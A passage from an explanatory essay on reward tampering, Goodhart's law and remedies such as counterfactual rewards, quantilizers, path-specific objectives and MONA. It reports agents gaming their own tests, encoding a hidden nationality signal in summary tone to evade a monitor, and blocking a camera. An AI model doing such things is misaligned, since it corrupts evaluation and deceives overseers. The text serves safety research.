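However, decoupling does not exactly separate tampering from gaming, because it removes the incentive for only some kinds of tampering. Uesato and colleagues describe an assistant that might make its user more generous with ratings in general, or might give the user simpler preferences. General generosity raises the ratings for all queries by nearly the same amount, so decoupling cancels it. But a user who has come to love addictive games will give higher ratings to games in particular, whichever action the assistant was taking when it asked, so decoupling does not remove the incentive for this kind of tampering.

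### Rewards the agent can discover but not choose

A different approach suits agents that plan ahead and know that their reward function will change as they learn. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the danger with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. The banker's reward function gives a reward of 10, and the doctor's gives 1.

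If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", choosing which parent to ask amounts to choosing a goal. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1, whichever goal is right. The child still asks her, because $10-1=9$ is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. Yet asking the father would have scored higher under both reward functions, with 10 instead of 9 under the banker's and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor's.

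Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that rule this out. A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent's policy makes no difference to the reward function it can expect to end up with, averaged over everything that might happen. The process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment $\mu$ settles what the reward function is, and the agent's history $h$ only provides evidence about $\mu$:

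$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

If the parents always agree, for instance, the child's question only reveals what was already the case.

They prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has the same expected reward function, after every complete history, as some uninfluenceable process. Finally, they prove that for any process an agent can rig, the reward functions can be relabeled so that the agent's best policy is to accept a result that is certain to be worse under all of them, as the child did.

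Being unriggable is not enough. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to win for its side. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions. Each function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but after the swap the agent earns its reward by losing, which is much easier.

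In a gridworld version of the career example, an agent correctly predicted that both parents would say "doctor". It avoided them and went for the money, because until it asked, it gave the banker's reward function a weight of one half. It calculated its reward as 4.9, but its reward under the correct function was $-0.1$. An agent with an uninfluenceable learning process went for the doctor's stethoscope and earned 0.9.

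The first of two ways to build such a process is *direct learning*, in which the agent tries to maximize the intended reward but treats the intended settings $\Theta_*$ as unknown. It uses data from the user only as evidence about them, updating by Bayes' rule. Suppose rocks and diamonds are equally likely to be the goal, and the user names the right one 90% of the time. If the user says "diamonds", the agent becomes 90% confident in diamonds. If the agent forges that message, it would have seen the same message under either goal, so its confidence should stay at 50%. In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to the user as soon as possible.

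The weak point is the *likelihood*, the rule that gives the probability of each message under each possible goal. Everitt and colleagues (2021) explain that the agent can't learn this rule from data, because it never observes the intended settings or the rewards that follow from them, so the designer has to supply it. If the designer's rule assumes that all messages come from a sensible user, the agent may treat forged ones as genuine. Direct learning therefore fits poorly with the first premise of the argument from removability, since it replaces the flawed reward function with a new specification that the designer also has to get right.

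The second way is to use a *counterfactual reward function*. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions to a new agent. If the agent is told to maximize the reward that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can't influence that reward. If it is told to maximize the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write its own. But if it is told to maximize the reward that would have been there if nobody had switched it on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope.

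The designer picks a fixed, harmless policy, and the agent works out what its reward function would have become under that policy. In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, the harmless policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that the function would then reward diamonds, so it collects them. The designer doesn't have to supply a likelihood, but the agent needs a good causal model of the user. It may also ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the harmless policy, which could include any correction that responds to something the agent has just done.

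Everitt and colleagues conclude that, under assumptions like those for current-reward-function agents, both designs leave the agent only one instrumental goal concerning the user's feedback, to make it more informative. A designer would mostly want this, but an agent seeking information might also interrogate the user by force, and neither design forbids that.

Unlike TI-ignoring agents, these agents can prepare for a correction they expect, but they are less flexible. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, the agent can almost certainly rig it, so the designers have to decide a great deal beforehand, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Everitt and colleagues propose combining the two designs in an agent that learns by an uninfluenceable process but ignores the possibility that this process itself will change.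 If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the process with one that always returns the present reward function, and the agent has no reason to resist.

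## Whether other Goodhart effects can be removed in a comparable way

The argument from removability also requires that no comparable change removes the other Goodhart effects. Current-reward-function optimization is the clearest case of removal, and it has three features that a comparable remedy should share:

- *It needs no information about the true goal.* The agent uses the reward function it already has, errors included.
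- *It gives up no optimization.* The agent still takes the best plan it can find, judged by its revised objective.
- *It holds as capability grows.* If the causal diagram is right, a better planner has no more incentive to tamper than a worse one.

Some remedies for tampering don't meet this standard. Belief-based rewards need a reward function that interprets the agent's beliefs correctly, and an agent trained with decoupled approval doesn't plan ahead. But the premise is false if any remedy for another Goodhart effect works as well as current-reward-function optimization.

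Garrabrant suggested mitigations for all four effects in *Goodhart Taxonomy*. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems for agents that are part of the world they act on, adds that the effects tend to appear one after another as optimization gets stronger, starting with regressional and ending with adversarial. A remedy that works for a weak optimizer may therefore not have been tested against the worst effects.

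### Regressional: correcting the estimate but not the choice

Suppose a chooser picks the highest-scoring of 100 options, and each score is the sum of a true value and some noise, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. On average, the chosen option scores about 3.55 but is worth only about 1.77, while the most valuable option is worth about 2.51.

A chooser who knows the size of the noise can correct for it by halving every score. The winner's estimate is then 1.77, which is correct on average, so the chooser is no longer disappointed. But halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so the chooser still picks the same option and falls 0.74 short of the best one.

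Shrinking does affect the choice if some options have noisier scores than others. A score of 10 with a noise variance of 4 shrinks to 2, while a score of 6 with a noise variance of 0.5 shrinks to 4, so the second option has the higher expected value. This requires knowing how noisy each score is, which is information about how the proxy relates to the goal. Garrabrant's other suggestion, using a proxy that correlates more tightly with the goal, also requires such information. In the example with 100 options, averaging two independent measurements of each would raise the winner's expected value to about 2.05, but some loss remains as long as there is any noise.

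Normally distributed noise is a fairly mild case. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results on very strong selection, where the outcome depends on how common extreme errors are compared with extreme values of the goal. If extreme errors are rare enough, optimization remains useful. If they are more common, the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected options falls to zero, and further optimization achieves nothing. In the worst case the correlation becomes negative, and further optimization makes the outcome worse. Proxy scores alone don't show which case applies.

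### Extremal: choosing a good action instead of the best one

Garrabrant's advice for extremal Goodhart is to choose an option with a high proxy value, but not so high that it leads into unfamiliar territory. Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* makes this advice precise. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

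A quantilizer starts from a base distribution $D$ over actions, such as the actions a human might take. It ranks these by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to their probability under $D$. No action can therefore become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $D$. It follows that for any cost $c$ that is never negative, even one the designer has not thought of,

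$$\mathbb E_{\text{quantilizer}}[c]\;\le\;\frac1q\,\mathbb E_D[c].$$

With $q=0.1$, a quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution. Suppose one of 1,000 equally likely plans does 100 units of hidden harm, the others do none, and the harmful plan has the highest proxy score. A maximizer always picks that plan, so its expected harm is 100. The expected harm is 0.1 under the base distribution and 1 for the quantilizer, which picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring plans.

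The designer still has to choose $q$. Suppose the average proxy score is 5 over all plans, 8 in the top tenth and 9 in the top hundredth. Subtracting the largest possible expected cost, $0.1/q$, leaves a guaranteed value of 4.9 for imitating the base distribution ($q=1$), 7 for $q=0.1$ and $-1$ for $q=0.01$. The right choice depends on the base distribution's hidden cost, which the proxy doesn't measure. *Embedded Agency* also raises the problem of how to estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk.

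*when to use quantilization*, an essay that restates Taylor's theorems, explains why milder changes to a maximizer don't give the same guarantee. For example, an agent that maximizes the proxy minus a penalty for unusual actions would still tend to settle on a single action, and that action could carry all of the hidden harm. If the designer limits how much more likely any action can be than it is under $D$, quantilizing achieves the highest proxy value within that limit.

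The essay also shows that the guarantee depends on hidden effects being only losses. Suppose the base distribution consists of two equally likely actions, one with a hidden gain of 1,000 and the other with a hidden loss of 1,000. These cancel out on average, but a quantilizer with $q=0.5$ might keep only the action with the loss. If hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only exact imitation has a guarantee.

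The bound holds however well the agent can rank its options, largely because the quantilizer doesn't use greater capability to select more strongly. Picking from the top tenth is only about 3.3 bits of selection ($\log_2 10\approx3.3$), and this doesn't increase when the agent gets better at finding plans.

Quantilization also offers some protection against tampering. In their 2017 paper on corrupt rewards, Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that visits every state and then picks at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$. If there are $k$ such states and at most $m$ of them are corrupt, the agent's expected true reward is at least $\delta(1-m/k)$. With $\delta=0.9$, $k=10$ and $m=1$, this lower bound is 0.81, whereas an agent that chooses the state with the highest observed reward might get no true reward. The method limits the harm without distinguishing a falsified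 reward from a mistake in the reward function.

### Extremal: stopping before the goal declines

An agent can also optimize the proxy normally but stop early. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) worked out when it should stop. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. The policy's expected reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of each frequency times its reward. The set of all possible policies then forms a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in the same space.

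Training moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90° apart, this raises both at first. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and has to move along it. The proxy keeps rising, but the true reward may now fall.

Let $\varphi$ be the angle between the direction of training and the proxy, and suppose the true reward points at most $\theta$ away from the proxy. In the worst case, the true reward is then at an angle of $\varphi+\theta$ to the direction of training. It is certain to rise only while this is less than 90°, which means

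$$\cos\varphi>\sin\theta.$$

The left side is the proxy's current rate of increase as a share of its maximum rate. With $\theta=30°$, training should stop when the proxy rises at less than half its maximum rate, and with $\theta=60°$, at less than 87% of it. A designer who is less sure of the proxy has to stop sooner.

Karwowski and colleagues trained agents in gridworlds and other small environments, with 30,400 data points. The true reward rose and later fell in 19.3% of the experiments without early stopping, and in none with it. But early stopping lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment, because it stops as soon as *any* reward function within the angle would start to decline. If the true reward lies outside the angle, early stopping may do no better than ordinary optimization.

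### What a guarantee has to assume

Recent results confirm that protection from a bad proxy has to come from information about the goal or from limits on the agent. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) considers an agent that a verifier trains, where the verifier is a program or model that judges outcomes. If the reward is never larger than $C$ in size, and the verifier's distribution of outcomes $V$ differs from the true distribution $V^*$ by at most $\varepsilon$ (measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence), then

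$$\mathbb E_{V^*}[R]\;\ge\;\mathbb E_V[R]-C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}.$$

With $C=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$, an agent that earns 0.9 according to the verifier truly earns at least 0.7. This bound holds however hard the agent optimizes, but only because the theorem assumes that $\varepsilon$ stays small. In practice, hard optimization may lead to outcomes the verifier misjudges, which would make $\varepsilon$ larger.

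*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains an agent for the worst case among a set of reward functions that correlate with the proxy. It proves that training converges to a point where small changes bring no improvement. Training for the worst case protects the true goal only if the true reward belongs to the set, so the designer still has to know roughly how closely the proxy correlates with the true reward.

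*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a more general limit. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical number of bits of information about the true reward. The paper also proves what it calls Goldilocks' Law, that for any amount of information about the goal, some proxy lets a sufficiently constrained agent do better than the present level.

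If this model is good, no remedy for a badly specified goal can meet all three criteria. The designer has to either supply an enormous amount of information or restrict the agent. Removing the incentive to tamper would not change this, since a current-reward-function agent still maximizes an imperfect reward function.

### Fooling a grader without touching it

A current-reward-function agent has no incentive to change the reward function it uses to evaluate plans, but it still has one to find plans that the function scores too highly.

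Suppose an agent plans trips using a fixed model of how much a client will enjoy an itinerary. The model is accurate except that it gives an absurdly high score to one itinerary in 100,000. An agent that compares 100 random itineraries will find one of these errors about 0.1% of the time. An agent that compares a million will find one more than 99.99% of the time, and will then choose a wrongly scored itinerary because it has the highest score. Searching for the highest score is enough to find the error, even though the agent hasn't tampered with anything and doesn't need to deceive the client or want to exploit the model.

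An agent that searches for the plan its reward function scores highest can find one that the function overrates. This is extremal Goodhart inside the agent's own planning. The change that removes the incentive to tamper doesn't help, because the error is in the agent's current reward function. Changing the function to reject suspicious plans creates a new function with errors of its own.

Real agents may not search this way. Somebody choosing between four holidays probably won't come across one that badly fools their own judgment, and a trained agent may likewise consider only a few sensible plans. Limiting the search would make the problem much smaller, but only by giving up optimization.

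### Adversarial: the other agent has its own objective

Suppose an online marketplace uses an agent to rank sellers by their customer reviews, and some sellers buy fake ones. The designer can make the agent score future outcomes with its current reward function, so that it won't alter the ranking formula. But the sellers will still want to be at the top of the list and will keep buying reviews.

Garrabrant says researchers understand very little about how to avoid adversarial Goodhart. He suggests keeping the proxy secret, for example by not telling employees which measures decide their bonuses, but he doesn't expect this to work against a superintelligent adversary. He also suggests choosing a very simple proxy and optimizing it so hard that an adversary has no room to add anything. If the proxy is how fast a plan reaches Mars, a plan that also builds a dangerous AI might score lower than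 one that only builds a rocket.

He stresses that this is not a good plan, because the fastest rocket might accelerate too hard for anyone on board to survive, which would be extremal Goodhart. A designer limits extremal Goodhart by optimizing less, so the two effects call for opposite measures.

The adversary can also arise within the agent's own search. *Embedded Agency* warns that a large enough space of plans or programs is bound to contain some that implement adversarial strategies. Here the designer controls the search, but has no known way to rule out such strategies without limiting the search.

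### Causal: leaving one path out of the objective

Causal Goodhart disappears when an optimizer only selects between existing options. Garrabrant gives the example of choosing an algorithm by its test results, which doesn't change how well the algorithm performs. An agent that acts on the world can't restrict itself to selecting, but Garrabrant suggests it could first check whether the proxy causes the goal.

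In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) change the agent's objective instead. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it, as with a person's political beliefs. Their objective counts only the effects of the agent's actions that don't pass through the delicate part.

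Write $Z$ for the delicate part, and let $\bar a$ be a default action. The agent scores an action $a$ by

$$\mathbb E\big[\,U(a,\,Z_{\bar a})\,\big],$$

the utility it would get if it took $a$ but $Z$ developed as it would have under $\bar a$. Since $a$ has no effect on $Z_{\bar a}$, the agent can't gain by influencing $Z$. In the causal influence diagram, this removes the path from the decision through $Z$ to utility.

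In one example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path beside a river.

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | reward 1, episode ends | reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short way | nothing happens | reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | the person falls into the river, reward 0 | nothing happens |

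A standard agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way, for a reward of 10. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent evaluates its plans as though the person stayed where they are now. Pushing them then doesn't make the short way worth anything, so the agent takes the long way for a reward of 1. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent plans from their new position and takes the short way. The agent can therefore respond to where the person is without moving them to get more reward.

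The reward function and the agent's observations remain intact in this example, so there is no tampering for the method to remove. The method needs neither a penalty for barging nor an estimate of how bad barging is. The agent still maximizes its revised objective, and a more capable agent would have no more incentive to barge. By the three criteria, the method does about as well as current-reward-function optimization.

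Farquhar and colleagues treat several remedies for tampering as special cases of their method. Current-reward-function optimization treats the reward function as delicate and holds it at its current value. Counterfactual reward functions let the reward function develop as it would under a default policy. Decoupled approval does something similar by sampling a second action from the agent's own policy. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome passes the directed-path test for instrumental goals. This result is equally general, and applies whether the outcome is a change to a reward function or a person falling into a river.

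The method removes only the incentive to influence the delicate state, so the state must also be *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with a simulated system that recommended ten types of article to ten types of user. They treated users' preferences as delicate, but not their loyalty, which a good service may legitimately earn. Their method slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. It did not stop the drift, because simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences.

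The designer also has to draw the causal diagram and decide which parts of it are delicate, which can be an ethical decision. Over more than one time step, the designer generally can't learn from experiments alone what an action would do if it left $Z$ unaffected, and so needs a simulator or further assumptions. Current-reward-function optimization avoids much of this trouble because a designer can often copy a reward function and query the copy, which isn't possible with a person's political beliefs.

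### MONA: removing the incentive to prepare for later steps

A designer who can't list every delicate variable could remove all incentives that run through later steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested this at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Instead of the sum of present and future rewards, MONA trains an agent to maximize only

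$$r^I_i+r^A_i,$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward for step $i$ and $r^A_i$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on. The agent can still take actions that pay off in the future, but only if the overseer expects them to.

MONA targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent needs at least two steps to get an undeserved reward. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a MONA agent has no incentive to control any state or reward after the current step. They tested MONA in three settings, giving its agents and ordinary agents the same supervision.

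In the first, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for code that passed had ten times the weight of the reward for valid and correct tests. In ten training runs, ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, so that it earned a high reward for poor code. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but did better on tests that the experimenters had held back. The ordinary agent had corrupted its own evaluation, so this is close to reward tampering.

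In the second setting, the same model processed synthetic loan applications. It rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalized any mention of it, and then accepted or rejected the application based on the rewritten text. The experimenters built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. In five training runs, the ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It described an English applicant's finances more sceptically than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. The agent's performance fell sharply when the experimenters changed the nationality on an application.

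The MONA agent's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as is possible without that information. Both agents almost completely avoided penalties from the monitor. The ordinary agent had passed a hidden message to its own later step, and MONA removed the incentive to do so. This was gaming, since the ordinary agent had not altered its reward function or falsified the function's input.

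The third setting was a gridworld with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 at each step. The episode ended when a camera detected a box going in. Blocking the camera with one box, a form of input tampering, let the agent push in both, which increased its total reward if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. An agent that planned far enough ahead did this, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended.

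MONA therefore prevented both tampering and gaming when they took several steps, but it prevents neither when one step is enough. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognized the tests and returned the expected answers. A MONA agent also has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its present action. Whether MONA prevents a failure depends on whether the agent has to prepare it in advance, not on whether it involves the reward process.

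Approval also has to come from a judgment of whether the action seems useful, made without observing its results. In another version of the loan task, the experimenters let a frozen copy of the model complete the task and used the result as approval for the first step. The agent again learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, because the frozen copy responded to that tone.

MONA gives up some optimization. With perfect approval, it would find the best policy, and with approval based on an expert's policy, it would do at least as well as the expert. But it won't learn a long-term strategy that the overseer can't recognize as useful. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would probably never have found AlphaGo's surprising "Move 37" against Lee Sedol. They recommended against using the method on the systems of the time.

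They also tested two agents in a series of auctions, expecting ordinary training to produce collusion. The agents tried signals such as revealing their price limit through their first bid, but ended up competing normally under both methods. The experiment therefore provides no evidence on whether myopia would help when several agents undermine a proxy together.

### Which failures have a path to cut

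| Remedy | Targets | Needs no information about the true goal | Gives up no optimization | Holds as capability grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current-reward-function optimization | reward-function tampering | yes | yes | yes, if the diagram is right |
| Shrinking estimates | regressional | no, needs the size of the noise | yes | the loss remains |
| Quantilizing | extremal | no, needs a base policy with a low hidden cost | no | yes, for a fixed $q$ |
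| Early stopping | extremal | no, needs a bound on proxy error | no | yes, if the bound is right |
| Keeping the proxy secret | adversarial | yes | yes | no |
| Path-specific objectives | causal | yes, but someone must name the delicate state | yes | yes, if the diagram is right and the state stable |
| MONA | multi-step hacking | no, needs an overseer's approval | no | only while the overseer can judge each step |

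The premise therefore doesn't hold for every Goodhart effect. Path-specific objectives can remove the incentive to push somebody into a river in much the same way that current-reward-function optimization removes the incentive to rewrite a reward function. The premise is more plausible if it is limited to regressional, extremal and adversarial Goodhart, for which none of these remedies meets all three criteria.

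Designs that remove the incentive to tamper with reward work on failures in which the harmful influence passes through something that the designer can name and that the agent doesn't need to influence to do its task. Some gaming fits this description. For example, a robot arm flipped a Lego block because its reward depended on the height of the block's bottom face. The designers could treat the block's orientation as delicate. The arm would then evaluate its plans as though the block stayed upright, and in those evaluations only lifting the block would raise its bottom face.

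Designers would first have to think of orientation, and most would do so only after seeing the arm flip the block. A reward function is easier to name in advance because the designer built it. In the boat race, naming a variable wouldn't help, because the boat earns reward by hitting green blocks both when it races properly and when it goes in circles. Cutting the path through those hits would also remove the reward for racing, and counting only some of them would mean writing a better reward function.

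Some tampering has the same problem. An assistant that learns from a user's ratings has to influence the user's mind to be helpful, for example by answering a question, but it can also influence the user's mind to get higher ratings for worse work. To remove the incentive for only the harmful influence, the designer has to separate the changes a user would welcome from those the user would not, which requires information about the true goal.

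## Whether removability makes tampering a separate category

The last premise of the argument from removability is that if a designer can remove a failure separately, the failure has a separate structure. Researchers who find the remedy striking have not drawn that conclusion. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that works around one defence of its reward after another, until the designer makes it evaluate plans with the reward function itself "and the problem vanishes". But it leaves open whether the problem was extremal Goodhart, causal Goodhart or a fifth type. Extremal Goodhart might fit because typical actions leave the source of reward alone and only actions with extreme scores interfere with it. Causal Goodhart might fit because intervening breaks a correlation between the source of reward and the behaviour the designer wants.

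### What "structurally distinct" could mean

Tampering does not have a causal graph of its own, which is one thing that calling it a separate category could mean. In tampering, the proxy depends on both the true goal and something else that the agent can change, and the same is true of some gaming. When the robot arm flipped the Lego block, the height of the block's bottom face depended both on whether the arm had lifted the block and on which way up the block was. The arm changed which way up the block was and left the reward program alone. The graph does separate tampering from the simplest form of regressional Goodhart, where the proxy's other cause is noise that the optimizer can select for but not change.

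Calling tampering a separate category could also mean that it responds differently to intervention. By Garrabrant's test, causal Goodhart disappears when somebody samples a high proxy value instead of causing it. Suppose a sensor reports a clean room on 100 of 1,000 ordinary days, and the room is clean on 99 of those 100. Anyone who picks one of the 100 days at random has a 99% chance of finding a clean room. If someone covers the sensor, it reports a clean room whatever the room looks like, so tampering is causal Goodhart by this test.

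The result changes if the sample includes agents that are free to tamper. Suppose a designer tries out 1,000 agents. For 999 of them, the reward is at most 1 and reflects how well they did the job, while one has tampered and earned 3. If the designer keeps the agent with the highest reward, they will get the one that tampered, even though they never touched a sensor themselves. If they instead picked at random from the top 100, they would get that agent only 1% of the time. Extremal Goodhart behaves the same way. The same act is therefore causal Goodhart for the agent that does it and extremal Goodhart for the person choosing between agents, so *Embedded Agency* reasonably leaves the question open.

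"Structurally distinct" could also mean that the failure occurs at a different point between the designer's intention and the running system. Krakovna and Kumar built their classification on this idea.

### From intention to running code

Krakovna and Kumar started from an existing scheme with three descriptions of an agent's objective. The *ideal* specification describes the designer's wishes perfectly, the *design* specification is the objective the designer states, and the *revealed* specification is the objective one would infer from the agent's behaviour. They added two more. The *model* specification is the best proxy available in the chosen formalism, such as the best reward function for a given set of states. The *implementation* specification is what a computer actually executes, including the code of the agent and its environment. They then matched the gaps between these specifications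 to Goodhart effects:

| Gap | What goes wrong | Goodhart effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal to model | the formalism can't express the designer's wishes exactly | regressional |
| Model to design | the stated proxy fails in unusual situations, as in gaming and side effects | extremal |
| Design to implementation | the agent exploits a flaw in the implementation, as in tampering | causal |
| Implementation to revealed | the agent's behaviour departs from its objective, as in unsafe exploration | none, since they treat this as a robustness problem |

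In this scheme, the boat that circles in Coast Runners is an extremal failure. Following the track is a local maximum of the reward, so no small change to the boat's route would earn more, but going in circles does. A broken vase is also an extremal failure if the reward function does not depend on vases. In both cases the designer stated the wrong objective.

Krakovna and Kumar give tampering the structure

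$$U^*\to U\leftarrow W,$$

where $U^*$ is the true goal, $U$ is the proxy and $W$ is something else that affects the proxy. In the gridworld with rocks and diamonds, $U^*$ is the number of diamonds the agent delivers, $U$ is its reward and $W$ is the settings of the reward function. $W$ could also be the human feedback that trains the function, the link between the world and the agent's observations, or the state of a shutdown button. The agent tampers when it changes $W$ to raise $U$ without affecting $U^*$.

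This explains why remedies for tampering modify the causal graph, but it explains less well why tampering belongs between design and implementation. If tampering came from a flaw in the implementation, the natural remedy would be to repair the flaw, for example by fixing the bug that lets the agent overwrite its reward. Current-reward-function optimization instead leaves the bug in place and changes the stated objective. One could just as well blame the design, since an agent whose objective is to maximize the reward it will receive pursues that objective when it tampers. In the gridworld, tampering doesn't require a bug, because the parameter tiles work as the designers described them.

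Krakovna and Kumar are themselves unsure whether the model specification divides regressional from extremal Goodhart, and they find that adversarial effects could arise anywhere between the ideal and the implementation. A failure's position in this chain is therefore weaker evidence about its type than the causal graph is.

### A subtype of causal Goodhart

If a designer can remove tampering by cutting the arrow from $W$ to $U$, that is what one would expect if tampering were causal Goodhart. In causal Goodhart, the optimizer raises the proxy by a route that doesn't serve the goal, so an agent that gets no credit for that route has no reason to take it. Path-specific objectives removed the incentive to push somebody into a river in the same way. If being removable by such a cut defined a separate category, that category would include the push into the river and would be hard to tell apart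 from causal Goodhart.

*Goodhart Taxonomy* defines causal Goodhart by a "non-causal correlation" between the proxy and the goal. This definition applies to a reward for delivering diamonds, even though delivering them causes the agent to receive the reward, because raising the reward by other means doesn't cause any diamonds to be delivered.

Manheim and Garrabrant had already divided causal Goodhart by where the optimizer intervenes, and tampering falls under several of their subtypes. An agent that overwrites its reward number sets the proxy directly, which is metric manipulation. An agent that tapes a fake diamond to its camera intervenes on an intermediary, because the observation is a causal step between the real diamonds and the reward.

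An agent that changes its reward settings fits neither description exactly. After it flips the diamond parameter, its reward still depends on what is in the goal area. The closest match is Manheim and Garrabrant's *normal cobra effect*, named after a story that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. In their model, a regulator gives an agent an incentive to raise a metric, and the agent changes a cause of the metric that the regulator had overlooked or assumed to be constant. Reward settings that a designer expects to stay the same are such a cause.

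Manheim and Garrabrant describe this as a form of causal Goodhart but list it under adversarial Goodhart, because somebody other than the regulator does it. They also note that their example of a teacher who changes test scores counts as metric manipulation only if the teacher is the regulator. The classification of reward tampering therefore depends on whether the agent is an independent party. They write the goal of an agent with an incentive as

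$$G_{\text{after}}=G_{\text{before}}+M,$$

where $M$ is the regulator's metric. A cobra breeder had goals before anyone offered a reward. An idealized reinforcement-learning agent had none, so $G_{\text{before}}=0$ and the agent wants only the metric. It is more like an instrument with which the designer optimizes the metric than like a cobra breeder, so its tampering is best seen as causal. An agent that had somehow acquired another goal, and tampered with its reward to pursue it, would be a case of adversarial Goodhart.

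For a pure reward maximizer, tampering is a subtype of causal Goodhart in which the agent raises its reward by influencing the process that produces it. Distinguishing this subtype is useful in practice because designers know about the process in advance and usually don't need the agent to influence it.

### Other ways to divide Goodhart's law

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of what happens when a policy optimizes a learned reward model, classifies active manipulation of the proxy, which would include tampering, as adversarial Goodhart. It treats causal Goodhart as a generalization of regressional Goodhart. In its example of causal Goodhart, informative answers tend to be long, so the reward model learns to favour length, and optimization produces longer answers that are no better. The paper says manipulation was unlikely in its own experiments because the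 models were not capable enough, and that its scaling laws might break down once models were. This is a practical reason to separate manipulation from milder causal effects, because measurements of those effects may not predict it.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* proposes removing regressional Goodhart from the list because the measure hasn't stopped working. If taller players are better on average at every height, then height is as good a measure among very tall people as it was before. The paper also calls adversarial Goodhart too broad and suggests subdividing it. One tentative subdivision is wireheading, in which an agent has so much influence over what it reports that deceiving the person it works for is easier than achieving the goal.

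In reply, Manheim argued that every failure involving several agents is a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. His argument would largely settle the disagreement between the causal and adversarial classifications, because tampering could work through a causal mechanism and still have an adversarial motive.

*Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* (2025), which Mateusz wrote for Convergence Analysis, is a more thorough revision. It traces all Goodhart problems to mistaken beliefs about how an intervention affects a target and how the target affects its measurement. These beliefs can be wrong about the *structure* (which variables affect which), the *function* (how strongly and in what way) or the *randomness* (how likely chance events are). In each case, the belief may have been wrong from the start, become outdated, or been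 made false by the intervention itself. Mateusz calls the last of these a *non-interference failure*.

Tampering looks like a structural error, and often a non-interference failure, because the agent's actions affect the reward through a side channel missing from the diagram. The error must be the designer's, since an agent that tampers may understand the causal relationships perfectly.

Mateusz's appendix on Garrabrant's four types of Goodhart failure would split tampering in two. It describes causal Goodhart as a failure to understand the structure, for example when the intervention doesn't cause the target. That category covers an agent that overwrites its reward and does nothing else. In regressional Goodhart, the intervention affects the measure both through the target and directly. That category would cover an agent that flips the diamond parameter and then delivers the diamond along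 with the rocks. The split doesn't help much in choosing a remedy, because current-reward-function optimization removes the incentive to tamper in both cases.

One can also classify Goodhart failures by how much damage they do. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a *weak* law, under which over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, from a *strong* law, under which it is harmful. They prove that which law holds depends on how often the gap between measure and goal takes extreme values. Majka and El-Mhamdi, in *The Strong, weak and benign Goodhart's law*, contrast this approach with sorting the law into variants, and add a benign form.

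Tampering can resemble either the weak or the strong law. An agent that sets its score to the maximum and stands still produces nothing of value but may do no harm, which resembles the weak law. The standard agent in the gridworld with rocks and diamonds brings the intended reward down to $-1$ per step, when it could have earned 1 without tampering, which resembles the strong law.

### Is the remedy only a different proxy?

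Current-reward-function optimization changes the quantity that the agent maximizes, so a critic can object that the designer has replaced one proxy with another. A good enough proxy removes any Goodhart failure, because maximizing a proxy identical to the goal also maximizes the goal. On this view, removing tampering shows only that the first proxy was poor.

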